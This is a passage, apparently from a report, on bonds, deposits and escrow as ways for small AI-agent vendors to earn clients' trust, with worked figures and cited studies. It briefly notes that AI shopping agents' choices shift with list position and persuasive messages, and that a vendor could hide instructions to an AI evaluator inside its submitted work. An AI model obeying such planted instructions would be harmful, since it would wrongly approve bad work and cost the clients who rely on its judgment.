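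The same study found another weakness in every model it tested. The customers' agents accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. This gives a new vendor a chance, because it can answer as quickly as an established one, but so can a dishonest vendor. Speed also helps only if the customer's agent contacts the vendor, and most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses in a long list of search results.

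The evidence on list position is mixed. In Bansal and colleagues' simulated market, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among three identical businesses, regardless of their order in the search results. In the mock shop, both models favoured the top row, and Allouah and colleagues found that telling models to ignore position did little to help. The results may differ because agents in the simulated market could question a business before buying. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites another experiment, ABxLab, in which changes to prices, ratings, product order and short persuasive messages each shifted several models' choices substantially and predictably.

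Newer models have since replaced the ones in these experiments, and even a minor update can change the results. When Google moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from a preview to its official release, the model switched from favoring the bottom row of the page to favoring the top, and market share moved substantially between products. A newcomer that won its first customers because of how one model chose products could suddenly lose that advantage even if its own service stayed the same.

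## Surety bonds and posted deposits

A vendor with no money cannot keep a promise to pay the client about $32,000 for any misdirected payment. A vendor can back such a promise with a posted deposit or a surety bond. Either one may also give a vendor that expects little future profit something to lose.

### Who bears the loss

Suppose the vendor skips its tests, the agent sends $20,000 to a fraudster, and the contract makes the vendor liable. With a deposit, the holder pays the client from the deposited money. With a surety bond, the surety pays the client and then bills the vendor for $20,000. With liability insurance, the insurer pays and bears most of the loss, because it has collected premiums from many vendors to cover such claims.

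| | Posted deposit | Surety bond | Liability insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the client | The holder, from the vendor's money | The surety | The insurer |
| Who bears the loss if the vendor has money | The vendor | The vendor, which must repay the surety | The insurer, apart from any deductible |
| Who bears the loss if the vendor has nothing else | The vendor | The surety, apart from any collateral | The insurer |

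A careless vendor always loses its posted deposit, even if the company has no other assets. Under a surety bond, the vendor loses only what the surety manages to collect from it.

### A surety bond step by step

Sureties do much of their business in construction. The US government requires a bond from the main contractor on federal building work worth more than $150,000, and most states have similar laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *SBA Surety Bond Guarantee Program* (2025). For the invoice vendor, the same process would work like this:

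1. Application. The client's contract requires a bond, and the vendor applies for one through a broker.
2. Screening. The surety examines the vendor's credit, its capacity to do the work and the character of its owners.
3. Indemnity. The vendor signs an agreement to repay whatever the surety pays out. The surety may demand collateral. It commonly asks the owners of a small company to sign as well, which puts their own savings and houses at risk despite limited liability.
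4. Premium. The vendor pays for the bond. Construction firms typically pay 1.5% to 3% of the contract amount.
5. Claim and payment. The client declares that the vendor has defaulted. The surety investigates and, if it accepts the claim, pays the client up to the bond's limit or pays another firm to finish the work.
6. Recovery. The surety pursues the vendor, the collateral and anyone else who signed the indemnity agreement.

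Two features of construction bonds fit an AI agent badly. First, federal rules generally set the bond at 100% of the contract price, which is a sensible measure of what it might cost to complete an unfinished building. The invoice vendor's contract is worth only $12,000 a year, and one misdirected payment can exceed that, so the surety would have to base the bond on how much money the agent can move. Second, a construction surety can hire someone to finish the job, but after a payment has gone to a thief, a surety can only pay compensation.

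### A vendor with nothing to repay

Suppose a surety issues a $35,000 bond to the newcomer with one client, charges 3%, and asks for neither collateral nor a personal guarantee. The bond protects the client well. But if the vendor skips its tests and the surety has to pay, the surety can claim only against a company with no assets. The vendor still saves $30,000 by skipping the tests, and risks only a 50% chance of being discovered and losing its $25,000 of reputational capital. The $1,050 premium does not change the vendor's incentive, because the vendor pays it whether or not it runs the tests.

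This is the judgment-proof problem again, with the surety as the unpaid creditor. A surety that understands the problem can protect itself in three ways, each of which affects the vendor differently.

The surety can demand $35,000 in collateral from the vendor. The bond then deters the vendor as well as a deposit does, and costs about as much as a deposit, plus the premium.

A surety can take a personal guarantee from the founders. A founder with $35,000 of equity in a house can put that equity at risk without selling the house or borrowing against it. This is the main advantage of a bond over a deposit, since an honest founder pays little more than the premium. A founder who rents and has no savings doesn't get this advantage, however good the agent is.

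A surety can also screen applicants and reject those who look likely to default. Screening alone does not give an accepted vendor a new reason to run its tests, but the vendor has one if a default would make it hard to get another bond. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Provisions for All Surety Bond Guarantees*, a small firm and its affiliates lose access to further government-backed bonds if, for example, a customer declares the firm in default. Because the rule covers affiliates, starting again through a related company is less useful.

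If every client insisted on a bond, a vendor that could no longer get one would lose all its business. An established vendor that would otherwise lose only two of its twenty clients after discovery would lose all twenty, and its expected loss would rise from $25,000 to $250,000.

### How large the deposit has to be

A deposit of B adds to what the vendor loses when its breach comes to light. The incentive condition becomes

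G ≤ p × (V + B).

The newcomer has $25,000 of the $60,000 in reputational capital it needs, so it must post a deposit of $35,000. A second client would double its reputational capital to $50,000 and reduce the required deposit to $10,000. With a third client it would need no deposit, so a deposit can temporarily substitute for a reputation.

However, if the vendor could otherwise use the deposit to grow, or has to borrow it, locking it up might cost 10% a year after any interest it earns. For the newcomer, that is $3,500 a year on a $35,000 deposit, more than half of its $6,000 annual profit. The client could cover this by paying about $290 more a month. If the client refuses, the vendor's future profit falls, which reduces its reputational capital, and $35,000 is no longer enough. The deposit would have to be $60,000, which would cost $6,000 a year, the vendor's entire profit. Gatta and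 colleagues' warning about oversized deposits applies especially to a vendor this small.

A deposit large enough to deter a vendor from skipping its tests may still be too small to compensate its clients if a release is faulty. The established vendor, for example, has enough reason to run its tests without any deposit, but if a faulty release cost each of its twenty clients $40,000, they would lose $800,000 in total.

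Theft is harder to deter. The established vendor could steal $2 million in a month, four times its reputational capital, so it would need a $1.5 million deposit even if discovery were certain. At 10% a year, that deposit would cost $150,000. The vendor's annual profit is only $120,000, so an honest vendor would lose $30,000 a year. To cover the cost of the deposit, it would have to add $625 to each client's $1,000 monthly bill.

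A $1.5 million surety bond would cost $45,000 a year at 3%, which the vendor could afford. But a vendor that steals $2 million can disappear with it, so the surety would also want collateral or guarantors worth about $1.5 million, and few small vendors have either.

Reducing what the vendor can take is more practical. If clients checked their accounts every week, the vendor could redirect only about $460,000 before anyone noticed, and its reputational capital would already exceed that. A bank could reduce the temptation further by letting the agent pay only approved suppliers.

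### What happened when Texas required bonds

The most thorough study of a bond requirement, Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), measured what happened to small and large oil and gas firms under a Texas law. A well needs sealing when it runs dry, and a small operator can avoid the expense by going bankrupt. The law, passed in June 2001, made operators buy outside coverage for damages beyond their own assets, at premiums that depended on their finances and safety record (American Economic Association, *Risky business*, 2019).

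Operators had to comply when they renewed their annual licences, starting in March 2002. The state assigned each firm's renewal month, and firms could not change it. So for a year, some firms needed a bond while otherwise similar firms did not yet need one. Boomhower compared the two groups' production in the same months. The *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* also uses Louisiana as a comparison, to check that a national event such as a fall in the oil price had not caused the changes.

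Many small firms left the industry. The table shows the estimated share of firms that left in the year before the requirement and in the year it took effect, with each year starting in March.

| Size of firm | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |
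| All firms | 9.2% | 14.9% |

In 2003 the rate for all firms fell to 5.5%, which seems to be lower than in any of the previous five years (Boomhower's reported figures start in 1998). Some of the firms that left in 2002 may therefore have been close to leaving anyway. The estimated effect of the requirement, based on the comparison with Louisiana, was 7.5 percentage points.

Many of these firms were tiny. A fifth of Texas operators had annual revenue below about $27,000, and four-fifths had less than about $1.05 million, in 2010 dollars. The established invoice vendor, with revenue of $240,000, would have fallen between those two figures.

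The smallest four-fifths of firms cut their production by about 5% when they came under the requirement. In the years just before and after, renewing a licence had no measurable effect on production. Small firms also transferred many of their leases, which give an operator the right to produce from a piece of land. The smallest three-fifths of firms transferred 15.6% of their leases in the year they came under the requirement, compared with 9.0% in adjacent years. For their better leases, the figures were 12.8% and 3.9%. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped, and Boomhower suggests that the costs of that production to society may have exceeded its benefits.

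Environmental outcomes improved. The number of new orphan wells, which firms leave unsealed when they exit the industry, fell from about 16 a month to about three. Violations of water protection rules fell by about a quarter overall and by a third among the smallest four-fifths of firms. Blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well) per active drilling rig fell by 69%, or by 51% when Louisiana served as the comparison.

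The evidence on blowouts is weaker than the evidence on exit. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual firms, so the figures cannot show that bonded small operators caused the decline. The analysis of blowouts and violations also compares outcomes before and after June 2001, when the law passed, rather than before and after the month each firm had to comply. Firms may have begun to behave better in anticipation, but something else that changed that summer could also explain the results, though the other rules Texas introduced around then were mostly procedural.

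The Texas bond requirement seems to have removed some of the worst operators and made others more careful, which is encouraging for a small agent vendor. The threat is that it was harder on small firms than on large ones. A later chapter discusses what that could mean for the agent market. The Texas requirement was compulsory, whereas an invoice vendor can usually find clients who don't ask for a bond.

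The bond requirement also did not solve the problem permanently. Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026) reports that Texas now has a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells. Oil & Gas Watch reported that the state set its bond amounts in the early 1990s and that they are far below the $20,000 to $40,000 it costs to seal a well. An agent vendor's bond would become inadequate much faster if the vendor went from one client to twenty in a year and nobody raised the amount.

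Operators can also sell a well before they have to pay to seal it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue wells are especially likely to move to low-revenue firms, and that transferred wells are less likely to be sealed. A vendor could similarly move its riskiest contracts to a new company with a small bond. Clients would need a contract that forbids this or requires the new company to post a bond as large as the vendor's.

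### Bonds for eBay sellers

BuySafe, a start-up from Virginia, brought surety bonds to eBay in 2003. Its founder, Steve Woda, had worked in surety and got the idea after a bad experience buying a computer on the site. *Hartford Guarantees eBay Sales* (Mogel, 2003) describes how BuySafe investigated sellers' credit history and other factors, and let those it accepted display its seal. If a seller broke the terms of sale, the insurer Hartford refunded the buyer, up to $10,000 per item and $50,000 per seller, and could then try to recover the money from the seller. According to the Massachusetts Bar Association, the service was free for buyers and cost sellers 1% of the winning bid.

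The bond covered the terms of the sale but not the quality of the goods. If the listing promised a refund to any dissatisfied buyer, the bond made that promise reliable, but if the listing promised little, the bond gave the buyer little protection. Similarly, a bond would be almost worthless to a client whose contract with an agent vendor disclaims all liability for the agent's output.

*An Empirical Investigation of Third-Party Seller Rating Systems in E-Commerce* (Clemons, 2007) concluded that BuySafe's bonds, which by then covered up to $25,000, made buyers willing to pay more and raised sellers' margins and revenue. But sellers chose whether to apply and BuySafe chose whom to accept, so the bonded sellers were probably already better than average.

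Sellers adopted the service quickly, but not as quickly as BuySafe had expected or theory suggested, possibly because the bond did not reach the sellers who needed it most. Newcomers would have gained by paying the 1% fee if a bond could have earned them the 8.1% premium that Resnick and colleagues measured for an established seller. But BuySafe aimed its product at high-volume "power sellers," who already had good ratings, and checked each seller's financial strength and credit. A seller with neither a record nor money had little chance of passing. BuySafe still exists, but its purchase guarantee now covers up to $1,000 and expires after 30 days.

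### Deposits behind a seller's claims

A seller can also stake money on a single claim, such as "this agent catches 99% of forged invoices." *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* tests this idea, which it calls a truth warrant. To get the "warranted" label, the seller locks up a deposit. A buyer who thinks the claim is false can pay a small fee to challenge it, and collects the deposit if the challenge succeeds.

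In *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), 250 people in the United States played up to seven rounds of a shopping game. In each round, they saw seven products from seven automated sellers and could buy up to three. All the sellers claimed to offer high quality, but some of the claims were false. All the players saw prices, brand names and ratings, and half also saw which products had a warrant.

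The paper works out how large the deposit must be for cheating to lose money. If a seller charges s, spends c on a low-quality product, and loses the deposit with probability p, the deposit must exceed

(s − c) / p.

In the game, a warranted product sold for 12 points, a low-quality one cost 2 to make, and the deposit was 8. A seller who falsely warranted a product still made 2 points after losing the deposit. An honest seller with a warrant made 6, so honesty was the better choice even though the deposit did not wipe out the whole profit from cheating. Any deposit above 4 points would have been enough to make honesty more profitable.

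The most profitable sale was a low-quality product without a warrant, which earned the seller 8 points. An optional deposit cannot deter such a seller unless buyers avoid products without one.

Buyers preferred the warranted products, which sold 0.31 more units per round than the others in the market with warrants and made their first sale about 3.3 rounds sooner. Part of this gain came at the expense of sellers without a warrant, who did worse than sellers in the ordinary market. Compared with products in the ordinary market, warranted products sold about 0.12 more units per round and made their first sale about 1.8 rounds sooner, which is still useful to a newcomer.

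The paper also reports that total sales were 11.4% lower in the market with warrants and that buyers gained less overall, largely because warranted products cost 20% more and players had the same budget. A more serious limitation is that the sellers followed fixed scripts, so the experiment can show that buyers respond to a deposit but not that a deposit makes sellers more honest.

*Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) presents what appears to be the same experiment as a way to govern AI agents that sell goods. The participants were again 250 humans. It is still unknown whether an AI seller would lie less if its owner had money at stake.

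### False claims and disputed proof

Some clients will try to claim a deposit unfairly. If the contract gave the client the entire $35,000 deposit after any breach, a client who had lost $500 would have a strong reason to look for a breach. The contract can instead pay the client its actual loss and send the rest to a charity. The vendor still forfeits $35,000, so the deterrent is just as strong.

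A client can still blame the agent for a mistake the client made. Suppose the client's bookkeeper approves a forged bill for $20,000, and the client thinks it has a 10% chance of convincing an arbitrator that the agent was at fault. The false claim is worth $2,000 on average. A fee of $2,250, which the client forfeits if it loses, would make the false claim unprofitable. But the same fee would discourage a client with a genuine loss of $2,000 and a 50% chance of proving it.

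Fees will not deter everyone. In the truth-warrant game, some buyers challenged true claims, even though the computer judge never made a mistake and each such challenge cost them money.

Real judges make mistakes, and proof is harder to obtain than in the game. Clients may leave because they suspect a vendor skipped its tests, but the vendor forfeits its deposit only if somebody proves it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that clients find out and leave, but only a 25% chance that one of them can prove the breach. The newcomer's lost profit still counts for $12,500, but each dollar of deposit now counts for only 25 cents, so the deposit has to be $70,000 instead of $35,000.

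The parties can make a breach easier to prove by choosing what triggers the forfeiture. They could, for example, require the vendor to file its test results with an independent party before each release, and treat a missing filing as a breach. Nobody would then have to reconstruct what the vendor did months earlier, although a dishonest vendor could file invented results.

Another option is for the vendor to forfeit the deposit after any misdirected payment, whatever the cause. Like a promised payment for each error, this costs the vendor of an unreliable agent far more than the vendor of a reliable one, so it helps clients select good vendors as well as deterring bad ones. But a careful vendor will occasionally lose $35,000 through bad luck, which may put a small vendor out of business.

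Someone also has to decide each claim, and neither the vendor nor the client can be trusted to do it. A court is slow and may cost more than the deposit is worth. An arbitrator whom both sides name in the contract is usually quicker. With a surety bond, the surety makes the first decision, but it isn't neutral either. A surety that holds no collateral has a reason to reject valid claims, while one that holds plenty can pay a doubtful claim and recover the money from the vendor.

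### Backing for vendors without capital

Sureties have long been reluctant to serve very small firms. A witness told Congress in 1976 that an underwriter might spend three or four days on a newcomer's application for a $25,000 bond, and could write four or five $10 million bonds for well-known contractors in that time. The $1,050 premium on the small bond would hardly cover the work, let alone the risk. The cost of screening can therefore exclude even a vendor that would never default.

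The US Small Business Administration (SBA) tries to fix this by sharing the surety's losses. If a small firm defaults, the SBA repays the surety 80% to 90% of what it loses. The SBA charges the firm 0.6% of the contract price and the surety 20% of its premium, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress has not put new money into the programme since 2010. In the 2025 fiscal year, the programme backed a record $10.6 billion in contracts for more than 2,200 small firms, especially in construction and manufacturing, according to the SBA's *Growth in Demand for Manufacturing Drives Record Surety Bond Guarantees in FY25* (2026).

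A surety that bears only a tenth of a loss has less reason to screen firms carefully. In 1982, the chair of a Senate committee described "the most insidious types of fraud" in the SBA's programme, and government auditors criticised its weak checks on applicants. The SBA now audits participating sureties and requires them to obtain an indemnity agreement from every firm and to pursue recovery after a loss.

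An agent vendor would probably struggle to use the programme. Its rules in the Code of Federal Regulations cover contracts for services, so a bond that guaranteed a year of invoice processing might qualify. But they exclude financial guarantees and warranties of performance, and a promise to repay a client for misdirected payments looks much like both. They also exclude fidelity bonds, which cover theft and other dishonesty. The programme therefore largely excludes the invoice client's two main fears, an expensive error and a stolen payment. The client's contract must also require the bond, so a vendor cannot get a guarantee just to attract customers.

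In 2024, the federal government raised the bond for an oil or gas operator's wells across a state from $25,000 to $500,000. The new bond would have exceeded the annual revenue of more than a quarter of Wyoming's operators, according to a state estimate in Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Oil And Gas Operators Cheer Delay Of Biden-Era 1,400% Bond Rate* (2025). The Trump administration reversed the increase, but some operators could not find a surety even at the old level. One company tried several times to buy a $25,000 bond, then had to post the full amount in cash. Wyoming has tried pooling as an alternative to individual bonds.

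Wyoming launched a $45 million bonding pool for its oil and gas industry in August 2026 (Jean, 2026, *Wyoming 'Future-Proofs' Oil And Gas Industry With Nation's First Bonding Pool*). The money comes from fees the industry had already paid to its state regulator, and a company called OneNexus runs the pool. Any operator in the state can use it to meet state and federal bond requirements without locking up its own capital. The pool is too new to show how many members will default.

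Agent vendors could set up a similar pool. If 100 newcomers like the invoice vendor each paid in $3,500, the pool would hold $350,000, enough to pay ten clients $35,000 each. But a member that skipped its tests would lose nothing beyond the $3,500 it had already paid, so the pool would compensate clients without deterring vendors from skipping tests. To deter them, the pool would have to screen its members, expel those that default, and have a claim on the founders' own assets, as a surety does.

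The pool would also need enough money to pay many claims at once. Ten claims would empty it, and one bad update to a shared base model could cause errors at dozens of member firms in the same week.

### Bonds for agent vendors in late 2026

No surety appears to advertise a bond designed for vendors of AI agents. The closest product may be the performance bonds that the insurer Chubb offers to technology firms, including software companies. But Chubb's *Commercial Surety Bonds for Technology Firms* lists its preferred clients as highly rated companies with strong credit, ample capital and a record of meeting their obligations. A new vendor's finances would probably disqualify it, though the small size of its bond would not, since Chubb has a department for bonds of up to $1 million.

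Insurers have moved sooner than sureties. Fortune (2025) reported that a start-up, AIUC, planned to audit agents and sell liability cover priced by how safe the agents are. Sureties may be slower because they have to predict which vendors will default and be unable to repay them, and small agent vendors are too new to provide much data.

A vendor and its client can already arrange a deposit without a surety. They need a bank or lawyer to hold the money, a contract that defines a breach, and an arbitrator to decide disputes. Finding the $35,000 is harder for the newcomer than making these arrangements.

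## Escrow for payment and for later claims

In escrow, a third party or a program holds the client's payment until the vendor has met the agreed conditions. The vendor has to wait for its fee but deposits none of its own money, so a newcomer that cannot find $35,000 for a deposit can still offer escrow.

Escrow secures the fee for a job. A client that pays the invoice vendor's annual fee of $12,000 in advance could lose all of it if the vendor disappears. If the client pays afterwards, the vendor may do the work and never be paid. Escrow protects both sides, because the vendor cannot take the fee early and the client cannot spend it on something else.

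The fees held in escrow can be much smaller than the damage a bad job causes. Suppose a client has put two months' fees, $2,000, in escrow, and the agent sends a $200,000 payment for new machinery to a fraudster's account. The client gets its $2,000 back, which is 1% of what it lost.

The deterrent is also weak. Even if clients were certain to discover skipped tests before releasing the fee, the newcomer would lose that $2,000 and its $25,000 in reputational capital. This $27,000 total is less than the $30,000 it saves by skipping the tests.

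### Alipay, Taobao and Eachnet

The best-known case of escrow between strangers is Alipay, which Alibaba created for trade in physical goods on its marketplace Taobao. Alipay held the buyer's money and released it to the seller once the goods had arrived in satisfactory condition. Its website opened on 30 December 2004, according to TechNode's *alipays ten years from payment service to online finance pioneer* (2014). MIT Technology Review's *Alipay Leads a Digital Finance Revolution in China* (2015) credits the escrow with easing buyers' fear of fake products and giving Alibaba a crucial early advantage over eBay.

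eBay had bought Eachnet, the first Chinese site of this kind, in 2003. Within a few years Taobao had 83.9% of the market for sales between consumers and Eachnet had 8.7%, according to *Why Ebay Lost to Taobao in China*. That article gives most of the credit to other features. Taobao charged no fees, and its built-in chat showed buyers which sellers were online. On eBay's Chinese site, only about a quarter of 500 sellers listed a Skype name, and few of those were online in the evening. The article's other evidence is thin (interviews with ten users), but Taobao offered all these features together, so nobody can say how much of its growth came from escrow.

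Protecting buyers can also backfire. Hongbin Cai, Ginger Zhe Jin, Chong Liu and Li-An Zhou studied Eachnet's early years in *More Trusting, Less Trust?* (2013). In their model, protection makes buyers more willing to deal with sellers they know little about. This can attract dishonest sellers more than honest ones and lead sellers who are willing to cheat to do so more often. Consistent with the model, stronger protection on Eachnet led to less favorable evaluations of sellers and was associated with slower market growth.

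How far this applies to escrow depends on who pays for the refund. If a marketplace pays and the seller keeps the buyer's payment, protection makes cheating easier. In escrow, the refund comes out of the seller's own fee, so a seller who cheats gains nothing if the buyer notices before the fee is released. If the buyer notices only later, the seller keeps the whole fee, and the buyer may have chosen less carefully because escrow seemed to make the purchase safe.

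### A job escrow for AI agents

Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose a standard for escrow between clients and agents on the Ethereum blockchain. It is still a draft. It handles payment and leaves ratings to separate systems such as ERC-8004. A job goes through these steps:

1. The client creates the job with a description, a deadline and an evaluator, which is the person or program that will judge the work. The client also chooses the vendor, either now or before paying.
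2. The two sides agree on a price, and the client pays it into a program on the blockchain.
3. The vendor submits a reference to the finished work, such as a digital fingerprint of a file.
4. The evaluator approves the work, and the program pays the vendor, or rejects it, and the program refunds the client.
5. If the deadline passes without a decision, anyone can trigger a refund to the client.

The draft lets the client name itself as the evaluator, so it can take the work, reject it and recover its payment. An independent evaluator can harm the vendor just as much by ignoring the job, because the client gets its money back at the deadline even if the vendor delivered on time. The draft provides no appeal. Its sample code also pays the evaluator's fee only if the evaluator approves the work, which gives it a reason to approve bad work.

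Some developers want different defaults. In the public discussion thread, also titled *ERC-8183*, one argued that payment should go through unless somebody objects, because disputes should be rare. Another wanted vendors to be able to correct rejected work and resubmit it. Automatic payment would protect vendors from evaluators that don't respond, but a client that noticed a fault late would lose its refund.

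The draft also describes an optional extension for jobs in which the agent needs the client's money, such as exchanging one digital currency for another. The extension passes this money directly to the vendor when the job starts. If the vendor keeps it and delivers nothing, the client recovers only the service fee. The client also recovers only the fee if the vendor delivers the new currency and the evaluator rejects the job, because the extension sends that currency back to the vendor.

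### When the agent handles the client's money

Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, address this gap with the Agentic Risk Standard. It keeps the fee in escrow for every job. When the agent also handles the client's money, an underwriter can cover that money, which means that it accepts the risk of a loss in return for a premium. Their example is a client that wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars:

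1. The client and the vendor agree on a fee of $2, and the client puts it in escrow.
2. The underwriter assesses the job and offers cover for a premium of $0.20, provided the vendor posts $1 as collateral.
3. If both accept, the system releases the $10. The vendor makes the exchange and submits the bank's receipt.
4. An evaluator compares the receipt with the agreement. If all is well, the vendor receives its fee and gets its collateral back.
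5. If the job has failed in a way the policy covers, the client recovers its fee and claims its loss from the underwriter, up to a limit. The vendor may forfeit its collateral.

If the client declines to pay the premium or the vendor refuses to post collateral, a human can still approve the job, but the client then bears the whole risk.

Hua and colleagues tested the idea on 5,000 simulated jobs. The typical job put about $55 at risk, and the agents failed 15% of the time on average, losing the entire sum. Clients judged each vendor from an imperfect memory of 100 past jobs and bought cover when they expected to lose more than the premium. Vendors almost always posted collateral when it was tiny, but only 10% of the time when it equaled the full sum at risk. If a vendor refused, the client went ahead without cover half the time.

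When the underwriter knew the true risks and charged only the expected cost of claims, clients chose cover for 44.6% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%. The underwriter lost $1,412 overall. A premium set this way should break even on average, so the loss was probably bad luck, but an underwriter that charges no markup has no margin to cover such a loss. It finished with a surplus at every markup of 10% or more. When the premium was doubled, clients chose cover for only 12.6% of jobs, and their losses fell by 24% instead of 61%.

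Misjudging risk cost much more. An underwriter that recognized none of the real risk set its premiums so low that clients chose cover for 82% of jobs, and it finished $67,483 in the red.

The simulation provides little evidence about deterrence. Failures fell by 12% to 23% in the runs with different markups, but only because demands for collateral stopped some risky jobs, and no simulated vendor became more careful. The figures for clients' losses also leave out the premiums clients paid. The simulation's 15% failure rate is far higher than that of an invoice agent that misdirects one payment in 10,000, though Hua and colleagues say they did not try to match real rates.

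Hua told Fortune that the standard makes user protection "deterministic, not probabilistic" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*). That is true only if the underwriter stays solvent and the evaluator judges correctly. Hua and colleagues regard estimating the risk as the main obstacle, and the next chapter covers how insurers approach it.

### Who decides whether the work is good

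The client is the simplest choice of judge. An invoice client gains $1,000 by unfairly rejecting a month's work. But if the vendor then stops serving it, the client loses an agent that makes it $3,000 a year better off, so a client that plans to keep using the agent has a reason to pay. A client with a one-off job has no such reason, unless other vendors hear about the rejection.

An independent evaluator removes that temptation but may take bribes. On a $2,000 job, a vendor that did no work could offer the evaluator almost the whole fee for its approval. A proposal in the *ERC-8183* thread would have evaluators post deposits and forfeit them for bad judgments. Software would assign evaluators at random so that clients could not choose a friendly one. If a corrupt decision has a 10% chance of being detected, the deposit must exceed $20,000 to outweigh a $2,000 bribe, and must be larger still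 if the evaluator can take several bribes before being caught.

The random assignment would give more jobs to evaluators with larger deposits. A group that supplied 30% of all the deposits would judge about 30% of the jobs, including some from vendors it secretly controlled.

#### AI evaluators

An AI evaluator is cheap enough for small jobs. In the *ERC-8183* thread, the developer of one such service, ThoughtProof, described a test in which three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek Chat) each assessed 100 prompts. They agreed on 49 of 50 clear cases and disagreed on 10 of 50 difficult cases, which the developer had written. Newer models may do better, but models that agree can all be making the same mistake.

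The rule for combining the models' verdicts also affects the outcome. In a trial that the developer reported in the *ERC-8183* thread, two models approved the work and one found too little evidence. The resulting score of 0.667 was below the required level, so the evaluator rejected the job. Suppose each of three models wrongly rejects 5% of good work and wrongly approves 20% of bad work, and their errors are independent.

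| Rule for payment | Good work rejected | Bad work approved |
|---|---|---|
| All three must approve | 14% | 0.8% |
| Two of three must approve | 0.7% | 10% |

Making the rule stricter reduces clients' losses but increases those of honest vendors. If the models tend to make the same mistakes, adding more models helps less than the table suggests. A dishonest vendor could also hide instructions to the evaluator in its work, as a fraudster can in an invoice.

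A simple program can answer questions that don't need judgment, such as whether a payment went to an account on an approved list. Research and creative work are harder to evaluate. A developer who had run a similar system since December 2025 wrote in the *ERC-8183* thread that building a reliable evaluator for such tasks took considerable trial and error.

#### The cost of a dispute

A human arbitrator can hear both sides but may cost more than the fee in dispute. Even a lower charge can deter the vendor. If arbitration costs the vendor $900 and it has an 80% chance of recovering a $1,000 fee, it would recover only $800 on average, so it drops the claim. A client that knows this can safely reject good work.

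Making the loser pay the arbitrator helps, because the same vendor would then gain $620 on average by pursuing its claim, while a vendor with only a 40% chance of winning would lose $140. But a client with no money left cannot pay the arbitrator either, so both sides would have to put the cost in escrow at the start. Taobao has settled some disputes more cheaply by letting panels of its users decide them.

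### Money held back for later claims

Even a perfect evaluator can judge only what is visible at delivery. Money held back after delivery, called escrowed liability, can pay for faults that appear later. Construction contracts often include a similar arrangement called retention.

Suppose the invoice vendor's clients pay 90% of each monthly fee at once and put the remaining 10% in escrow for 12 months. Each client deposits $100 a month. After a year, the balance per client levels off at $1,200, because the vendor receives the oldest $100 deposit as each new one goes in. The established vendor, with twenty clients, has $24,000 in escrow.

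The escrow balance is more than enough to cover routine errors. An unreliable agent that misdirects one payment in 10,000 does so about once every three years for each client. Since the average bill is about $333, the expected loss is $120 a year, a tenth of the balance.

Large or late claims are different. The table is based on an error in the last month of the contract, after which the balance falls by $100 a month. The delays are illustrative.

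| Claim | Loss | Months until the client notices | Balance left | Share of loss covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average bill paid twice | $333 | 2 | $1,000 | All |
| One forged bill | $20,000 | 1 | $1,100 | 5.5% |
| Large payment to the wrong account | $200,000 | 2 | $1,000 | 0.5% |
| A series of small forged bills | $6,000 | 14 | $0 | None |

Holding the money for 24 months would double the balance to $2,400 and leave $1,000 for the last claim. It would add almost nothing toward the second and third claims, which are too large for any reasonable share of a $1,000 fee to cover.

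The arrangement costs the vendor little and needs no capital at the start. If waiting for money costs the vendor 10% a year, a $1,200 balance costs it $120 a year, or 2% of the annual profit on that client. But escrow cannot replace the newcomer's $35,000 deposit. Even if the newcomer left its entire $500 monthly profit in escrow, it would need almost six years to save that much.

Escrowed liability is more useful against an owner who plans to close. If the established vendor's owners meant to close in six months, they had only about $56,000 of profit left to lose, too little to make the tests worthwhile. If their contracts let clients keep the whole escrow balance when the vendor skipped its tests, the owners would have about $75,000 at stake, allowing for the delay in receiving the money. With a 50% chance of discovery, they would then run the tests. Part of the balance also stays at risk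 for a year after the business closes, when its reputation is no longer worth anything to them.

The client should not hold the money, because it could refuse to hand it over, and the vendor would then face the same expensive dispute over a smaller sum.

### Limits on what the agent can lose

A client can also limit how much the agent can lose. For example, it could have its bank require a person's approval for any payment that takes the month's total to new or changed accounts above $1,200. The bank would hold the $200,000 payment until someone had reviewed it, and the $1,200 in escrow would cover all the agent could send to such accounts in a month without approval. The agent could still pay a known supplier twice, but the client would know whom to ask for the money back.

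Human approval takes staff time, and a person may approve a convincing forgery. A limit also affects the incentive condition differently from a deposit. It reduces G, the gain from cheating, when the cheating is theft, but not the $30,000 the vendor saves by skipping its tests.

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes using trust between market participants to limit what buyers can lose to vendors they have little reason to trust. Each participant trusts certain others up to a fixed sum. If a client trusts one vendor with $1,000, and that vendor trusts a second with $600, the client can pay the second vendor up to $600. The payment goes through at once, and a program on the blockchain reserves the same amount of trust along the route until the client gives feedback. Good feedback frees the reserved trust and adds the payment amount to the client's direct trust in the vendor. Bad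 feedback permanently removes the reserved trust. If the client gives no feedback before a deadline, the program frees the reserved trust.

At any moment, honest participants together can lose no more than the trust they have extended to dishonest ones. Fake (Sybil) identities do not raise that limit, however highly they rate one another. Zhang and colleagues added up to 10,000 of them to their test networks, and the possible loss did not change. The possible loss grew 10,000-fold with two simpler rules, based on the number or the value of good ratings.

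This would limit the fees the invoice client could lose to a fraudulent vendor. It would limit the agent's own payments only if the client's suppliers joined the network too. A fraudster's new account would then have little trust, and the $200,000 payment would probably fail. But nobody would compensate the client for payments that did go through.

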